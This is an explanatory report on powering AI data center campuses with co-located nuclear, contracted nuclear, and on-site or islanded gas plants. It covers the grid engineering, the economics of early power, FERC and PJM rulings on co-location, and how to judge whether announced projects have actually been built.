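# Siting AI training beside dedicated nuclear and gas plants: how to judge the strategic consequences

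## The arrangements, and why companies choose them

An AI campus is a site with one or more data centers where companies train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training a large model uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the chips and their cooling need a lot of electricity day and night. Most large campuses get that electricity from the public grid. Since 2024, however, some companies have put campuses beside existing power stations or built gas plants on site, mainly because a new grid connection can take years. Whether such a campus is more reliable than an ordinary one, or more of a burden on its neighbors, depends on how it is wired and what its contracts allow. Company announcements are often vague about both.

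### Power, meters and connections

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, roughly what a thousand microwave ovens draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI data centers. The five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list will each pass 1,500 MW by the end of 2028. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at about 2,263 MW.

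Those figures cover only the power for computing equipment, called "IT power". Cooling and other services need additional power. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) put the usual total provision for sites in Texas at 1.4 to 1.5 times the IT power. (They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and energy.) A campus advertised at 1 GW may therefore need a supply of either 1 GW or 1.4 to 1.5 GW, depending on whether its owner quoted total power or IT power.

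To reach an ordinary customer, electricity travels from a generator through a transformer that raises its voltage, over high-voltage transmission lines, and through a substation that lowers the voltage again. Local distribution lines then carry it to homes and shops. A gigawatt campus connects to the transmission system directly, or close to it. A grid operator has to keep supply and demand matched from second to second. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, runs the transmission system and its markets across 13 states and Washington, D.C. Generators there earn money for the energy they deliver and, through a capacity market, for being available at times of peak need. Customers buy either firm service, which the operator plans to provide at all normal times, or non-firm service, under which the operator can order them to reduce their draw when the grid is short of power. The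 industry calls this reduction curtailment.

A meter counts electricity where a customer's wires meet the grid's. Everything on the grid's side is in front of the meter, and everything on the customer's side, including any generator there, is behind it. A power station joins the transmission system at its point of interconnection. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power. Its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) defines co-located load as a customer physically connected to a generator's facilities on the generator's side of the point of interconnection.

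A campus behind that point is still connected to the grid through the plant, as long as the plant itself stays connected. PJM (2024) said in guidance it has since withdrawn that a co-located load remains synchronized with the transmission system and benefits from it. Synchronized machines turn in step, at 60 cycles a second in the United States, and their combined spinning mass provides inertia, which is resistance to sudden changes of speed. An islanded campus, which runs on its own generation with no grid connection, has to provide its own inertia. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) complain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that developers nonetheless use "off-grid", "islanded", "co-located" and "behind-the-meter" almost interchangeably. The amount of power the grid connection lets the campus draw is a safer guide than the label.

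### Four ways to supply 1,000 MW

The answer matters most during a forced outage, when a generator stops without warning. The table shows four ways of supplying the same campus, which draws 1,000 MW in total.

| Design | Generation | Grid connection | Supply left if all of that generation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-located nuclear | One 1,260 MW reactor next door | The plant exports its surplus; the campus may not draw from the grid | The campus's own backup |
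| Contracted nuclear | A reactor elsewhere on the grid | 1,000 MW of firm service | 1,000 MW |
| Grid-connected gas | 1,200 MW on site | Imports of up to 250 MW | 250 MW, plus backup |
| Islanded gas | Roughly 1,100 to 1,400 MW on site | None | The campus's own backup |

Co-located nuclear causes the most abrupt change for the grid in the first minute after a generator fails. A 1,260 MW reactor feeding a 1,000 MW campus sends the other 260 MW to the grid. If the reactor stops and the campus stays connected, the campus immediately starts drawing 1,000 MW from a grid that had been receiving 260 MW. The operator then has to find 1,260 MW, most of it for a customer it never planned to serve. Horger (2024), in *Co-Located Load Guidance*, a presentation for PJM, works through a smaller case in which an 800 MW generator fails and the 300 MW load beside it starts drawing from the grid. His remedy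 is equipment that disconnects the load along with the generator.

FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes such a scheme at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which has two 1,260 MW reactors. With the scheme, the grid in the example loses only 260 MW, but the campus loses its entire power supply. Batteries power the servers at first, and diesel generators, if the campus has them, usually start within a minute.

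A second reactor on the same site does not take over automatically either. The terms PJM filed for Susquehanna ruled out an automatic switch to the other unit and required PJM's authorization beforehand. FERC rejected that filing, and in December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer services that let a co-located campus draw a set amount from the grid, so newer projects may keep part of their supply. Energy Central's *FERC dumps PJM data center-nuclear plant co-location plan* reports that Exelon and AEP, two utilities that opposed the filing, argued that nuclear plants also depend on the grid, since they need electricity to operate and cannot run disconnected from it. If they are right, this design cannot be islanded when it uses a nuclear plant.

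With contracted nuclear, a reactor shutdown has little effect on the campus. The owner has signed a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, but the campus draws from the grid like any other large customer. When the reactor stops, inertia slows the fall in frequency, other generators raise their output, and the campus still receives its full 1,000 MW. The owner has a gap in its contract deliveries, but the campus's physical supply depends on the grid as a whole. According to Pandey and colleagues, the grid averaged 99.93% uptime over ten years, equal to about six hours without power in a year. Such a campus is "nuclear-powered" only by contract and depends on the grid as much as a steel mill does.

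For a campus with grid-connected gas, the effect of losing the plant depends on how much power the campus may import. Holbrook and colleagues compare two 1,000 MW data centers, each with 1,200 MW of its own generation. If the import limit is 1,000 MW, the grid can supply the whole data center when the plant fails. If the limit is 250 MW, the campus must find or shed at least 750 MW, fast enough to keep its draw within the limit. The smaller connection is the more relevant case, because a company that could promptly get 1,000 MW from the grid would have had little reason to build the plant. Losing a single unit is much less serious, because the other units and the grid can together cover the loss.

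When a generator fails on an islanded campus, only the campus's other generators can replace its output. Pandey and colleagues describe two fleets for a 200 MW site. In the first, 23 gas engines of 11 MW run at about 80% of capacity, and if one fails, the other 22 increase their output slightly. In the second, seven 30 MW turbines run at about 95%. If one fails, the other six can produce at most 180 MW, which leaves a gap of 20 MW until an eighth turbine starts. Starting it from cold takes five to ten minutes. Flywheels, which store energy in a spinning mass, last only 5 to 30 seconds, so batteries have to cover the rest of the wait or the campus has to shed a tenth of its load.

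A larger plant needs proportionally less spare capacity if its turbines are small. A 1,000 MW load would need about 35 such turbines, and if one failed, the other 34 could just meet it. Three 400 MW turbines would not be enough, since losing one would leave 800 MW. Islanded plants are bigger than their loads because they include spare units, which help if a turbine fails but not if the gas supply stops. The two 200 MW examples have 286 MW and 270 MW installed, while one large Texas campus adds only 10 to 17% for redundancy.

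The harm from a sudden loss of power depends on what the campus is doing. Training jobs tolerate interruption fairly well, Pandey and colleagues argue, because large clusters of chips often break down anyway, and the builders of two big training sites, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas, left out diesel backup. A campus that answers users' requests tolerates interruption less well. Designs also change with time, so a project's description should carry a date. Many companies treat on-site gas as "bridge power" until the utility delivers a connection, after which the generators become the backup. Others plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime while running off the grid and expect a later grid connection to add another nine, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, cuts the expected outage from about 88 hours a year to about nine.

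### Why early power beats cheap power

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but companies pay the difference to avoid waiting for a grid connection. *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power and data center projects, reports that the wait can be as long as seven years. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so even a moderate wait could leave a finished campus idle. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a connection was many years away, and Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

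A 1,000 MW campus forgoes close to $1 billion in revenue for every month it sits idle, based on a December 2025 estimate by Pandey and colleagues that a business renting out AI computing takes in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. Signed contracts suggest that the estimate is, if anything, low. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026) cites an agreement between the data center company IREN and Microsoft worth $9.7 billion over five years for 200 MW of IT capacity, or $9.7 million per megawatt a year. It also cites deals by another provider, Nebius, at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year.

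The extra cost of the electricity looks small by comparison. Modo Energy puts power from on-site gas engines at $125 per megawatt-hour, against $66 from the grid. A 1,000 MW campus running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the $59 difference comes to about $517 million a year. Modo Energy estimates the extra cost at 2 to 6% of revenue, depending on the contract.

Holbrook and colleagues price a plant for an islanded campus with 1 GW of IT power at about $5 billion and calculate that an AI company could earn that back in 20 days. This assumes the company earns $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling a model's answers. Renting out the machines instead earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so payback takes five to six months. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* gives up to $50 billion a year for large blocks of computing available soon. The firm has customers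 in the on-site power business, and its higher figures rely on its own simulations, so the contract prices are a better basis for a public decision.

These figures are all revenues, but a company deciding whether to wait should look at profit. A campus that opens late also buys its chips late, which delays that expense. The case for opening early is strongest when the company has already ordered the chips and is paying interest on them, as Modo Energy's argument assumes. A training campus also sells nothing while it trains, so the rental price only indicates what its owner would have to pay for the same computing elsewhere. Even so, in a year when the grid can offer no power, on-site gas costs about $0.5 billion extra and makes possible $10 billion or more in revenue, so it is worth using if the campus would keep more than about 5% of that revenue as profit before the extra cost. Once grid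 power is available, it becomes the better choice, which is why so many owners plan to switch.

This motive explains some of the four designs better than others. It explains gas, but it explains co-located nuclear only where the reactor already exists. Even there, the grid can limit how much power the campus takes. PJM found that Susquehanna could divert 480 MW to the neighboring campus without material effect, but that diverting more would require transmission upgrades. Contracted nuclear does not shorten the wait, because the campus still needs its full grid connection. Companies choose it for other reasons, such as a predictable price or a claim to low-carbon power.

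On-site gas can be slow as well. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*, the later edition of Cleanview's analysis, that an air permit alone may take a year or more and that only about 2 GW of some 90 GW announced was running by mid-2026. The wait for a grid connection may also shrink. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed in November 2026 to study large customers and new generators together in a single one-year review. A quicker study would weaken the case for building a private plant, though any new lines required by the study would still take time to build.

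### Who decides what

In the United States, FERC regulates how generators connect to the interstate transmission system, the terms of transmission service, and wholesale sales. States control retail sales, the siting of power plants and lines, the mix of generation, and local distribution. *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that states also decide how transmission costs are divided among classes of retail customer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and oversees their safety and security. It must approve uprates, which raise the output of existing reactors, but it does not choose who buys the power or set the price.

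FERC and the states share jurisdiction over a co-located campus. FERC regulates the generator's connection and any use the campus makes of the transmission system, while the states regulate the sale of power to the campus, which is a retail sale. PJM (2026), summarizing FERC's December 2025 order, described these jurisdictions as overlapping rather than leaving a gap. FERC has been careful not to exceed its authority. In June 2026 it declined to assert new jurisdiction over the connection of large customers, according to the law firm White & Case. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that in October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for such customers, partly because the rules for curtailing those without matching new generation intruded on state authority.

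Texas's main grid lies largely outside FERC's control over rates. A state law requires the Texas utility commission to review certain deals between large customers and existing power plants.

Islanded gas shifts most of the regulatory authority to the states. Because the plant has no grid connection, FERC has no transmission service to regulate, although it must still approve any interstate pipeline built to feed the plant. The state decides on siting and on whether an outside company may own the plant and sell electricity to the campus. State or local agencies usually issue the air permit too, under federal standards. Developers therefore look for jurisdictions with favorable rules. The data center at Colossus 2, a campus owned by Elon Musk's xAI, is in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the state line. Its power plant is across the line in Mississippi, where, Holbrook and colleagues report,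 the state let the first turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit.

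## Checking what has been announced, contracted and built

Most of the power plants that developers have announced for American data centers have not been built, so anyone judging a project has to check how far it has got. Of the roughly 90 GW that Thomas found at 59 data centers in June 2026, 2.2% was operating, 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% was announced or in early planning. Nuclear deals also require a check of how the power is delivered, because most of the reactors have run for decades but the campuses usually receive their power over the public grid.

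### How far a project has got

Five labels cover most projects: announced, permitted, tenant signed, under construction and operating. Projects reach these stages in different orders, so it is better to record a date for each stage than to give a project a single label. The GW Ranch gas plant in Texas had its air permit about seven months before its tenant was publicly known. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico had a customer, OpenAI, while its permit was still in dispute. xAI ran turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, before the state's Permit Board approved a permanent plant there in March 2026.

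Announcing a project costs a developer very little. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, quotes Thomas as saying that developers often pursue several sites but intend to build on only one, which creates "phantom" projects. Planned data centers are also harder to trace than planned power plants because only the plants appear in public lists of projects waiting for a grid connection. Data center owners also work through holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

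For a gas plant, the air permit is often the most informative public document because it may list the exact machines, but it is weak evidence that anyone will build them. Holbrook and colleagues found a Texas filing for a 560 MW plant using fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The applicant paid a $900 fee and was authorized in 26 days. Texas had only confirmed that the equipment met preset emissions limits, so the developer could have obtained the authorization without a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

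The operating limits in a permit matter as much as the list of machines. The first application for the eastern half of Project Jupiter, in November 2025, covered turbines that could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The applicant asked for a cap of just under 249 tons because a plant that reaches 250 tons faces a longer federal review. If emissions rise in proportion to output, the cap would have limited the turbines to an average of 48% of their capacity, so using installed capacity as the plant's output would have overstated it by a factor of two.

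Fuel contracts are a useful check on permits. The developer of a campus called Nexus Hubbard has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation. Its contract with the pipeline company Energy Transfer provides enough gas for about 750 MW of the engines on order. More gas contracts may follow, or the developer may have asked for a large permit as a hedge, as Holbrook and colleagues suggest. Until more contracts appear, 750 MW is the better estimate of how much generation the campus can run.

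A signed tenant is stronger evidence than a permit because lenders want to see a long-term customer before they finance a plant. Customers, in turn, want a credible schedule, which the developer cannot offer until it has paid deposits on the equipment. Some tenants sign separate contracts for the data center and its power, and they risk paying for whichever is finished first while the other is late.

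Securities filings are the place to look for such commitments, because listed companies generally have to tell investors about contracts large enough to affect their results. The delivery dates can be more informative than the price. Microsoft's $17.4 billion agreement with Nebius, for example, provides for nine deliveries of computing capacity in New Jersey. Seven depended on a 400 MW on-site gas plant starting up in 2026, and in June Nebius was still struggling to get the plant's air permit, according to Cleanview. Holbrook and colleagues report that by September Nebius had switched to 328 MW of fuel cells.

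Satellite images are the best test of whether construction has started. Fermi America, a company planning a very large private power grid for data centers in the Texas Panhandle, described its Project Matador on its website as under construction. Cleanview's images from the first half of 2026 showed no noticeable work for months, because Fermi had no tenant and could not raise the money to build without one. Four other projects with about 2 GW between them were already running, so Fermi's case does not prove that the whole trend was hype, as some analysts concluded.

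Images can also reveal plants that the press has missed. The Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, had four finished blocks of gas engines by August 2026. Its gas plant is one of the largest on-site plants operating in the country, yet it had received almost no media attention, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (Thomas, 2026). But an image of installed turbines does not prove that they are running or have permits.

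It works best to combine these documents, as Thomas (2026) did for GW Ranch in *Scoop*. The developer, Pacifico Energy, had received a Texas air permit for 35 gas turbines in January. In early August Amazon filed three state construction permits for data center buildings. Thomas checked satellite images of the location given in the air permit records and found fresh land clearing, dated July 24. Amazon then confirmed that it had acquired the site and planned to buy the plant's power. So by August GW Ranch had a permit and a tenant and was in the earliest phase of construction, but there was no visible sign that work on the power plant itself had started.

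### How a project is wired

Contracts for gas and for electricity delivery usually show whether a campus is in front of or behind the meter. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is in front of the meter because the utility, Entergy, will supply it over the grid. A new 13-mile pipeline will feed the gas plants that serve Hyperion, but Entergy owns those plants and is the pipeline's customer. At a behind-the-meter site, the campus owner or a company that runs the on-site plant would normally hold the gas contract.

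A campus that buys nuclear power is in front of the meter if a utility carries the electricity to it under its ordinary delivery service, even when the reactor is next door. Companies rarely state this plainly in announcements, but some phrases are good clues. A buyer that "subscribes" to a plant's output, or supports an uprate that adds capacity "to the grid", is nearly always describing a financial arrangement.

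A campus can also connect to an existing gas plant. In May 2026 the Texas utility commission approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. This differs from building new generation because the plant's output was previously available to everyone else on the grid.

If a campus is due to switch from its own plant to the grid, as Amazon plans for GW Ranch, utility filings are the best evidence of when it might switch and how much grid power it could then draw.

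### The nuclear deals

Only one of the main nuclear deals has involved a campus beside the plant, and the companies planned to switch it to grid supply in 2026. Talen Energy, which runs the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, sold the neighboring campus to Amazon in 2024 and supplied it directly. After FERC refused to allow an increase in the direct supply, the companies signed a new contract in June 2025 for 1,920 MW until 2042. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* reports that, under this contract, Talen sells the power to Amazon as a retail supplier, the plant sends its output to the grid, and the local utility, PPL, delivers it.

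The size of the contract already suggested that Amazon would take some of the power through the grid. The campus was planned for 960 MW, half of what Amazon agreed to buy, and the contract lets Talen deliver to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania. Power Magazine reported that the existing 300 MW direct supply would continue until a refueling outage in spring 2026, when the rewiring was due. Once that work is complete, Susquehanna belongs in the contracted nuclear category. Anyone citing it as a working example of co-location should first look for a filing from Talen or PPL on whether the rewiring has happened.

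Only about a quarter of the power in Google's October 2026 agreement with Constellation Energy is additional supply. Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026) gives the total as nearly 3.6 GW. Google will buy 2,700 MW of that for 15 years from Constellation's existing plants in PJM. A separate 20-year agreement supports the additional 890 MW, which will come from uprates at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the first of them due by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

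*Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) reports that Amazon had signed its own 20-year contract with Constellation on September 30, for a 190 MW expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Oracle announced a different kind of commitment two days later, at Point Beach in Wisconsin. It would subscribe to part of the existing output of two reactors that started up in the early 1970s, and would absorb about $300 million of the plant's rising costs. The announcement included no new capacity, and the state's Public Service Commission still had to approve the plan.

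The table adds the deals that Microsoft, Meta and Google signed earlier, with the sizes and terms the companies gave at the time.

| Buyer and plant | Announced | Size | Route of the power | Stage of the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Crane (formerly Three Mile Island 1), Pennsylvania | September 2024 | 835 MW | Grid | Restart of a closed reactor |
| Meta, Clinton, Illinois | June 2025 | 1,121 MW | Grid | Existing reactor; contract starts in June 2027 |
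| Amazon, Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | June 2025 | 1,920 MW | 300 MW direct at signing; grid delivery planned from spring 2026 | Existing reactors; full volume due by 2032 |
| Google, Duane Arnold, Iowa | October 2025 | 615 MW reactor | Grid | Restart of a closed reactor |
| Meta, three Vistra plants, Ohio and Pennsylvania | January 2026 | 2,176 MW existing, 433 MW uprates | Grid | Existing reactors; uprates to follow |
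| Meta, Oklo, Ohio | January 2026 | Up to 1,200 MW | Grid | New reactors, not yet built when announced |
| Meta, TerraPower | January 2026 | Up to 2,800 MW | No shared site announced | New reactors, not yet built when announced |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | September 2026 | 190 MW uprate | Grid | Contract signed |
| Google, Constellation's PJM fleet | October 2026 | 2,700 MW existing, 890 MW uprates | Grid | First uprate due by 2028 |
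| Oracle, Point Beach, Wisconsin | October 2026 | Part of the plant's output | Grid | Existing reactors; needed state approval |

Excluding Oracle's share, which has no stated size, these contracts cover about 7.9 GW from reactors that were already running. Uprates and restarts would each add about 1.5 GW, and another 4 GW would come from reactors that were only planned when Meta signed. Buying existing output changes who pays for it but doesn't increase the total supply. Constellation argues that such contracts still help the grid because a guaranteed income keeps old plants open. This is a good argument only for reactors that would otherwise close.

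If a campus starts drawing power in 2027 and the uprate its owner is supporting comes online in 2028 or later, other plants on the grid have to cover the difference until then.

### The gas plants

The generation that companies have actually built beside their data centers is gas, and xAI built most of the early capacity. In mid-2026 it had 1,498 MW of turbines operating at Colossus 1 and 2, about three-quarters of the on-site capacity then running at American data centers. Satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across the two sites and foundations for many more. In March, Mississippi approved a permanent 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant for Colossus 2, but Gaffney (2026) reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that in September dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion. Colossus 1 has used its turbines as bridge power, a temporary supply until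 the grid can serve the site.

Vantage's Virginia plant is much smaller. Its eight turbines have supplied all of the data center's power since September 2025, and the company plans to connect to the grid eventually. In Ohio, the energy company Williams is building the 278 MW Socrates North plant for Meta, with 22 turbines and engines, according to Cleanview. Meta and another developer, EdgeConneX, had 736 MW under construction near Columbus in June. That was roughly two-thirds of all on-site capacity then under construction at American data centers, by Thomas's figures.

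OpenAI has several large sites that depend on gas, some of them under Stargate, its building program with Oracle and other partners. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe applied to build its own 16-inch pipeline to the site's Duroc power plant. That application is firmer evidence than a pipeline on a map. In Shackelford County, Texas, an off-grid campus with 1.4 GW of IT power was about to start operating in September 2026, on more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. The engines total over 2,100 MW, about 1.5 times the IT power.

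Project Jupiter in New Mexico is much further behind. It has a customer and a great deal of committed money, but in September 2026 it had neither a permit nor gas. After thousands of public comments, the developer had withdrawn its turbine applications that April and switched to fuel cells. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceeding. The same month, the gas pipeline missed its contractual start date, still without an approved route, and the pipeline company moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2,450 MW in mid-2028.

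In June Thomas said that OpenAI and Anthropic together held leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power, about five times what was operating in the whole country. In October he said Anthropic had grown during the year from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest. Its main Texas campus, backed financially by Google, is to have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. A separate deal with the engine supplier Enchanted Rock covers another 300 to 500 MW. A lease belongs under "tenant signed", so none of this capacity should count as built without further evidence.

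| Company and site | Size of the on-site supply | Design | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee and Mississippi | 1,498 MW | On-site gas; Colossus 1 has moved toward grid power | Operating, mid-2026 |
| Vantage, Virginia | Eight turbines | All power from on-site gas; grid connection planned | Operating since September 2025 |
| Meta, Socrates North, Ohio | 278 MW | Behind the meter | Under construction, 2026 |
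| OpenAI and Oracle, Shackelford County, Texas | Over 2,100 MW | Islanded | About to start, September 2026 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | One plant, Duroc | On-site gas beside a grid connection | Developer had applied for its own pipeline by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2,450 MW | On-site fuel cells running on gas | Customer signed; permit halted and pipeline late, September 2026 |
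| Anthropic, main Texas campus | Over 1,500 MW | Off-grid | Planned, September 2026 |
| Microsoft and Chevron, near Pecos, Texas | 2,000 MW | Off-grid | Announced June 2026 |
| Amazon, GW Ranch, Texas | 7,650 MW installed, 5,000 MW delivered | Islanded at first; grid service planned | Permitted, tenant confirmed, land clearing, August 2026 |
| Fermi America, Project Matador, Texas | Several gigawatts planned | Private power grid | No tenant and no visible work, June 2026 |

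Amazon's Texas plant and GW Ranch are the same project. Someone compiling a list from news stories could easily count it twice, under Pacifico's name and under Amazon's, with two different sizes. *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, gives its size as 7.5 GW. The air permit lists machines with a combined nameplate capacity (maximum rated output) of 7.65 GW, but gives 5 GW as the power the plant would normally deliver, which is the figure to compare with the campus's demand.

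The figures for Microsoft's project with Chevron differ in a similar way. Thomas describes it as 2 GW of off-grid gas, while Holbrook and colleagues give 2.7 GW of nameplate capacity. Spare units would account for a gap of that size.

### Why the national counts disagree

Cleanview and the research firm BloombergNEF have each published totals that grew sharply during 2026. Some of these figures are available only through news reports. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's March count, and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports a later one. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, has the most detailed version of Cleanview's October figures.

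| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What the count covers | Total | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview (Thomas) | 46 US data centers | 56 GW | Not given | Not given |
| March | BloombergNEF (Bloomberg Law) | 115 projects worldwide, almost 90% in the US | About 114 GW planned | About 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| June | Cleanview (Thomas) | 59 US data centers | About 90 GW | About 1.1 GW | About 2 GW |
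| August | Cleanview (Hürriyet Daily News) | Around 60 data centers | 97 GW | Not given | About 2 GW |
| September | SemiAnalysis (Holbrook and colleagues) | Binding equipment orders for AI sites | 75 GW | Not given | About 3 GW of IT power by year-end |
| October | Cleanview (Newsroom America) | More than 100 US gas plants | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| November | BloombergNEF (EconoTimes) | Gas plants proposed beside data centers worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US | Not given | Not given |

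Geography accounts for little of the difference. BloombergNEF counts projects worldwide and Cleanview only those in the United States, but even BloombergNEF's US total of 165 GW is far above Cleanview's 115 GW. The rules for including a project matter more. BloombergNEF's November total includes proposals at every stage and on any timetable, and EconoTimes stresses that it is not a forecast of construction. Cleanview also switched from counting data centers in June to counting individual gas plants in October.

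Totals based on nameplate capacity overstate delivered power. At GW Ranch alone, installed capacity exceeds delivered power by 2.65 GW, more than all the on-site capacity operating in June. Cleanview's October tracker lists delivered power separately, but only where it is disclosed by a developer or in a permit.

The SemiAnalysis figure excludes projects announced only in a press release, but it is still about twice the roughly 35 GW that Thomas counted in June as permitted, under construction or operating. This is partly because developers order turbines before they have permits, since delivery can take years. An order commits the buyer to pay for a turbine, but the turbine can still end up at a different site. Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market for delivery slots, some of them from failed projects, and report that one slot sold for 16% above its fixed price. A binding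 order is therefore good evidence that a turbine will run somewhere, but weaker evidence that it will run at a particular campus.

Growth in the totals is also weak evidence that data centers are shifting from the grid to on-site power, because total planned data center capacity grew at least as fast. Cleanview's 56 GW in February was roughly 30% of all planned American data center capacity, and its 90 GW in June was just over 25%.

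"Under construction" is the label used least consistently. BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 GW in that category in March, based on permits, news reports and company announcements. Three months later, Cleanview applied a stricter test, using satellite images to check whether work on the generation itself had begun, and counted about 1.1 GW.

Cleanview's later figures are hard to reconcile. When he launched the tracker on October 21, Thomas wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since the June report. Four times the June figure of 1.1 GW is a little over 4 GW, far short of the 15.8 GW that Newsroom America attributes to Cleanview. The firm may have revised its June figure when it began tracking each generating unit, or the larger number may include the full planned capacity of any site where some work has begun. In that case, one project the size of GW Ranch could add more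 than 7 GW as soon as work started. Without a published definition, it is safer to treat about 4 GW and 15.8 GW as the ends of a range.

The operating figures agree much more closely. Thomas wrote in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which implies just under 4 GW, while Newsroom America gives 4.9 GW. SemiAnalysis' figure of 3 GW of IT power would need 4.2 to 4.5 GW of supply at the usual ratio for Texas sites. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is therefore 4 to 5 GW.

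That is more than Cleanview expected. In June the firm forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, it forecast 5 GW if delays were widespread and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant stayed on schedule. By October the operating total was already close to the low forecast for 2027. Most of the 115 GW may never be built, but skepticism about the announcements has so far been a poor guide to how soon the serious projects would start running.

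## Reading the rulings that decide how much grid service a campus gets

How much power a campus may draw from the grid depends on its service agreement as well as its wiring, and campuses with identical plants can have very different agreements. In PJM's region, FERC has spent two years deciding what those agreements may contain. It first rejected one contract, for the campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant. It has since ordered PJM to offer services that let a campus choose how many megawatts it can draw and accept a matching risk of curtailment.

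### The Susquehanna contract

An interconnection agreement sets the terms on which a power plant connects to the grid. PJM asked FERC to approve an amended agreement for Susquehanna that would have raised the plant's direct supply to the campus from 300 MW to 480 MW. FERC expects these agreements to follow a standard form, so PJM had to show that something particular to Susquehanna made different terms necessary. On November 1, 2024, FERC found that PJM had not shown this, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter.

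PJM had relied partly on its general guidance for co-located loads to justify the terms. In response, FERC questioned whether PJM meant to offer the same terms to every similar plant. If it did, the terms belonged in PJM's tariff, the published rates and rules that apply to everyone and that other companies can contest before they take effect.

Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He considered the rejection a setback for reliability and national security. He also called the arrangement the "first of its kind", according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*. If he was right, the project's novelty was a reason to allow unusual terms. But the majority worried about what would come next, and other companies were already planning similar campuses.

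The ruling did not ban co-location, and it left the existing 300 MW supply in place. When FERC upheld the decision in April 2025, it said other companies could still file nonstandard agreements for co-located loads. Talen and Amazon did not wait to see how such a filing would fare. Their June 2025 contract moved the campus to grid supply, so they no longer needed the amendment.

### Common rules for PJM

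On February 20, 2025, FERC ordered PJM and its transmission owners, the utilities that own the high-voltage lines, to "show cause", which meant they had to defend the existing rules or say how they would change them. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not specify what service a co-located campus had to take or ensure that the campus paid for the benefits it received. Transmission owners were also handling similar requests differently. PJM answered that its tariff was adequate but could be improved. It set out eight possible arrangements, three of them already available, and supported only five of the eight.

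On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, which is the legal finding that allows it to impose new rules. FERC found that companies could not tell what steps they had to take, and that PJM had no service suited to a campus willing to limit its draw from the grid. Planning for such a campus's full demand could lead PJM to build lines that nobody needed.

FERC also found in the order that a campus uses the grid even when it draws no power from it. A campus's demand changes from moment to moment, and PJM adjusts its generators only every five minutes. The grid absorbs the variation in between through a service called regulation. A connected campus also benefits from black start, the ability of certain plants to restart the system after a blackout. FERC therefore required a campus on one of the new services to pay for regulation and black start on its entire demand,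 even if it never draws power from the grid.

Every co-located campus now needs a transmission customer, usually a utility or power supplier, to take service on its behalf. A plant owner that does not want to name one can disconnect the plant from PJM and supply the campus off the grid. That option suits gas plants better than nuclear ones, which may be unable to run without a grid connection.

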